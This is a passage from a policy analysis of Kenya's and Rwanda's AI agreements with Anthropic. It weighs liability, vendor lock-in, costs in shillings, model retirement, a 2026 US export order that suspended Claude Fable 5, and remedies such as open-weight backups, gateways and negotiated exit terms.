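Whether the registry could recover money from Anthropic would depend on their contract. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 did not guarantee accurate answers and capped its liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous year. A registry using free credits would have paid nothing, so it could probably recover almost nothing. Free pilots therefore leave nearly all the risk with the government. If a Nairobi software firm had built the assistant, the registry could claim against it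 more easily, but a small firm may not have the money to pay.

A follow-on agreement should name the official responsible for the service. The registry should keep its own record of each question, each answer and the model version that gave it, because an investigation months later would be impossible without one. The registry could also promise to cancel any penalty a person incurred by following the assistant's written answer. That would be fair to the shop owner, and the cost of the cancelled penalties would give the registry a good reason to fix mistakes quickly.

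### The dispute over Rwanda's agreement

Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future* reported that the details of the MOU had not been shared. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Devex that the announcement was about adoption rather than local capacity, and called it "a nice way to put market capture". On this view, free credits and training are a way to win customers.

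Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that the MOU may not bind anybody, but the dependence it creates will be hard to undo. He asks who would be accountable if Anthropic retired a model, changed its prices or handled data differently. No parliament, international body or civil society group had to review the terms, because no rule anywhere requires such a review for an AI partnership. He contrasts this with clinical trials, where review boards protect patients who have no part in the contract, and with government financial systems, where foreign companies face audits. He also worries about the next deal, which might involve a weaker government or a police force.

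Anthropic and Rwanda describe the MOU as a way to build capacity. Anthropic says the collaboration prioritises training, responsible use and local autonomy in how Rwanda introduces the technology. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, wants systems that work at national scale and suit the local context, and her ministry promises "strong country ownership". Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, has acknowledged the danger. *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a few days after the Kenyan signing he set out tests for whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market for it.

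Sofi concedes several points to the other side. He expects real benefits, including better decision support for health workers and AI access for students who would otherwise have none. He considers Rwanda one of East Africa's most deliberate adopters of technology and describes its choice as a calculated bet on attracting partners early. He also thinks that Anthropic's public safety commitments exceed those of most companies, and that it was not unusual for the two parties to sign a non-binding document.

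His description of Anthropic as already "load-bearing infrastructure" in Rwanda seems premature. He wrote a month after the signing and cited no Rwandan service that would have stopped working without Claude. His main comparison is with Huawei, which built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks and whose equipment governments now find very expensive to replace. The comparison exaggerates the cost of replacing a language model, at least in the early years, because that is mostly office work, while replacing a mobile network means sending crews to thousands of masts.

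Alayande's criticism holds up better. The announced terms fund the use of Claude, and neither side mentions money for Rwandan models or computers. But adopting Claude can also build capacity, because a programmer who learns to build, test and repair a service on Claude gains skills that mostly work with other models. After the three years, Rwanda could check whether it had gained that capacity by asking a government team to replace Claude in a working service without Anthropic's help.

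Outsiders have more power in Kenya than Sofi's account of Rwanda suggests. A consumer group and a senator challenged the US health agreement in court, and the High Court eventually struck it down. But a lawsuit comes after the signing and can stop a useful programme along with a bad clause. Sofi proposes disclosure rules, standard terms on prices and retired models, and an outside review before public institutions build core work on commercial AI. These measures would cost everyone less than a lawsuit. Sofi wants the African Union to lead, but Kenya could adopt them without waiting for it.

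### How a ministry gets locked in

Vendor lock-in means that a customer cannot change suppliers without high cost or disruption. It usually develops through many small decisions that each seem unimportant at the time.

The programmers of the registry's assistant, for example, would write instructions, or prompts, telling Claude which rules to follow and when to send a question to a clerk. They would adjust the wording over months as they found what Claude misunderstood. Another model would misunderstand different things, so the prompts would need adjusting again. The software around the model might also rely on features that only Anthropic offers, or that other companies offer in a different form.

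Data can also make it hard for the registry to change suppliers. To find the right rule for each question, the assistant might use a search index in which a model has turned every document into a long list of numbers. Lists made by one company's model don't work with another's, so the registry would have to rebuild the index if it switched. That is easy if it has kept the original documents in ordinary files, but difficult if staff have spent two years uploading them to a supplier's website and deleting their own copies.

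Staff also become attached to a product. Officials who have learned one product's menus will resist switching to another, and programmers whose certificates name Claude may prefer jobs that use it. The managers who chose the supplier may also be reluctant to admit that a different one would be better.

If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and uses 4,000 tokens for each, it needs 400 million tokens a month. At $10 per million, the price assumed earlier for testing, the monthly bill is $4,000. Credits might cover all of it during a pilot, but when they run out, the registry must pay $48,000 a year or close a service that the public has come to expect.

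Anthropic sets its prices abroad and in dollars, so a ministry's bill in shillings can rise even if the dollar price doesn't. The shilling lost about a fifth of its value against the dollar in 2023. A monthly bill of $4,000 would have cost about 490,000 shillings at the start of that year and about 630,000 at the end. Competition has often lowered the price of AI models of a given ability, but a ministry can't count on future price cuts when it sets its budget.

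Anthropic also retires old models. In 2025 it promised customers at least 60 days' notice before doing so. A start-up can retest its product in that time, but a ministry that needs a committee's approval for each change may need longer.

By a rough estimate, a well-run service could still afford to leave Claude. If two programmers who each earn 250,000 shillings a month spent a month changing the software and prompts, their pay would come to 500,000 shillings (about $3,900), roughly one month's bill for the model. Graders would need perhaps another 80 hours to repeat a test of 800 answers. The estimate assumes that the registry has a good set of test questions and programmers who understand the software. Without them, nobody could tell whether the replacement was safe, and the registry might stay with Claude only because switching felt dangerous. A ministry with 30 undocumented services would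 find it much harder to switch than one with a single expensive service.

### The US order of June 2026

A supplier can also become unavailable because its own government intervenes. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to DW, they shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 mostly for vetted organisations.

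Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented.

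Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disagreed with it, arguing that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

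On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, although customers who used it through the large cloud companies had to wait longer. Users abroad had been without the model for 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

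For most public services, the practical damage would have been small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it became unavailable, so hardly any ministry could have built something on it. Agencies using older Claude models would have noticed no change. This is a good reason to run public services on models that have been on sale for some time, although nothing in the episode suggests that the US government's power to restrict models is limited to new ones.

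The legal lesson is more worrying for Kenya because the order expressly covered foreign nationals, which under US law includes almost every Kenyan official. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept Fable 5 while Kenyans lost it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the order, calls it an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans, and perhaps easier for a US government to issue.

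A Kenyan contract could not have kept the model running, because Anthropic would not have broken US law for a customer. A contract could still entitle a ministry to prompt notice, a refund and access to an equivalent older model. The reported terms of the Joint Declaration don't include continued access, although Thigo met Anthropic's leadership in the month the models became available again.

Fable 5 was also slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A government team that had tested Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again in July. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customers' data on Fable 5 to help it detect misuse, so a clinic that wanted zero retention for its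 patients' notes would have had to choose another model.

Anthropic had closer ties to the US government after the dispute. It promised officials early access to its most powerful models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. American officials may therefore have read the report on the covert Kenyan posts before anyone in Nairobi did, though Anthropic hasn't said whether they saw it early.

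The US government also has reasons not to do this often. Munga describes an official policy of exporting American AI, from chips to finished applications, to allied countries, and buyers will hesitate if the seller's government may suddenly cut them off. A long suspension of ordinary models for a friendly country seems unlikely, but a ministry should plan for a short one, as it would for a power cut.

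### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest protection is a way to work without AI. If the registry's assistant were unavailable for 19 days, clerks would face about 63,000 extra questions. At five minutes each, these would take 5,250 hours, or about 55 clerks working full time for the 12 working days between the suspension and the return of Fable 5. The registry couldn't keep 55 spare clerks for an outage, but it could publish the 50 most common answers on an ordinary web page, keep a small telephone team and extend filing deadlines automatically during an outage.

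Open-weight models give stronger protection, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running its copy whatever the developer or a foreign government decides. They may also be good enough for the registry's work. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of the reported flaws, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has released earlier Kimi models for anyone to download. But finding a few software flaws doesn't show that a model is good at company law in Swahili, so the registry would have to run its own test.

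The registry would also need computers. If it rented a server with eight specialised processors at $2.50 an hour each, the cost would be:

8 × $2.50 × 730 hours ≈ $14,600 a month

That is more than three and a half times the $4,000 bill for Claude, and it doesn't include paying anyone to maintain the server. The server becomes cheaper only if several agencies share it and together ask about four times as many questions. A smaller model that fits on one processor would cost about $1,800 a month and might be enough for simple questions about deadlines.

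Skilled people may be scarcer than processors. In a column carried by allAfrica, Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. He found two people, both booked for the year. Nairobi has a larger technology industry, but Kenya is short of such experts too. A practical compromise is to pay a commercial company to host an open-weight model. The registry would not have to manage the server and could move the model to another host if the first failed.

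The government could change AI models more easily if it built a gateway, a small program that sits between its services and the AI companies. Each service sends its questions to the gateway, which passes them to whichever model the government has chosen, so programmers can change supplier in one place. Anthropic has also made switching easier by publishing the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to databases and other tools, which OpenAI and Google have adopted. However, a gateway needs permanent staff, and if it breaks, every service that uses it stops. It also tends to hide the features that made one supplier attractive. After each change of model, staff still have to adjust prompts and test answers.

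Exit terms cost less to put in place, but Kenya needs bargaining power to get them. A contract could require a year's notice before Anthropic retires a model, a fixed price in shillings for two years, help with moving to a competitor, and credits that stay valid until the service has launched. Anthropic would probably resist the first two, because keeping an old model running for one customer uses computing capacity and a fixed shilling price would shift the currency risk to the company. Even six months' notice would be a large improvement on 60 days. Kenya might get better terms by negotiating jointly with Rwanda and other African governments, since together they would be a more valuable customer.

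Using several suppliers is the most obvious remedy, but also the easiest to get wrong. Each additional supplier means another contract, another data-protection assessment and another round of tests. A second American company would protect Kenya from a price rise or a technical failure at Anthropic, but much less from restrictions imposed by the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at around the time of the Anthropic order. A backup should therefore come from a developer outside the United States, or be an open-weight model that the Kenyan government has already downloaded.

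The government doesn't need all of these for every use. Thirty chat accounts for drafting letters need little more than a rule that staff save their work elsewhere. The registry's assistant should have a tested backup model and reasonable exit terms. A system that clinics or benefit offices couldn't work without for a week should also have a copy of an open-weight model ready to run, and staff should switch to it for a day every few months to check that it works.

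### Kenya's other partners

Kenya has signed AI agreements with a variety of organisations, but they would not all protect it from the same risks.

The partnership with India and Italy adds the most variety. Kenya's Ministry of ICT's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026) describes a plan to spread voice-based AI that works in local languages and with poor internet connections. The partners plan to share multilingual voice models and affordable computing, and they list data ownership among their concerns. Their target sectors include agriculture as well as health, education and public services, which the Anthropic declaration also covers. This work could reach people whom a Claude chatbot on a website would miss, such as farmers who can't read English or afford mobile data.

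The partnership's legal form is as loose as the declaration's. Kenya's ICT secretary, Mary Kerema, signed a Letter of Strategic Intent with an Italian ministry's AI hub and the EkStep Foundation, an Indian charity. India's IT minister watched the signing, but the Indian government did not sign. The ICT ministry runs this partnership while other offices guide the one with Anthropic, so someone will have to prevent two teams from building competing assistants for the same clinics. If the teams cooperated, a voice model from one partnership could turn a caller's Swahili into text, and Claude or another model could draft the reply. Kenya could then keep the voice model if it changed the supplier of the model that drafts replies.

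The first project under the Hoover Institution agreement, on El Niño, could improve flood warnings. But Hoover, which is also American, is a research partner and can't replace a company that supplies a model.

In June 2026, Munga proposed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which would tie Kenya more closely to the United States. No African country had signed such a deal by then. Her version would cover seven areas, including computing, rules, skills and finance, with joint work on models for local languages. Some of this would help Kenya build things for itself. Kabogo had said in February that the two governments were discussing "integration into the American AI stack", along with data centres, reliable power and financing. Whitehead reported further talks in July, with data governance on the agenda.

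Munga recognises that such a deal must avoid creating new dependence or lock-in, and warns that disputes over other issues can disrupt these deals. The United States paused its agreement with Britain during a trade dispute, and its health agreement with Zambia stalled after the United States linked the aid to minerals. Disputes over trade, security or Kenya's relations with China could cause similar disruption.

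Local computing capacity would make several of the remedies easier, but it has been slow to arrive. In 2024, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a $1 billion digital investment in Kenya that included a data centre. Munga notes that the project faces implementation difficulties. Until Kenya has more computing capacity of its own, its government will probably rent at least some processors from abroad if it wants to run an open-weight model.

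Most of Kenya's named partners are therefore American, though they do different jobs. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* announced a partnership with Kenya on AI, data flows and digital skills. Two years later, the same department sent the letter that cut off Fable 5 for every foreign national, with no reported exception for partner countries. If Kenya does negotiate a Technology Prosperity Deal, it should ask for advance warning of any export control that affects its public services, and for permission to keep essential ones running while the two governments talk. Washington might refuse, and even if it agreed, a non-binding deal could not force it to keep its promise. But Kenyan ministries could at least use a refusal to decide how much to spend on a backup.
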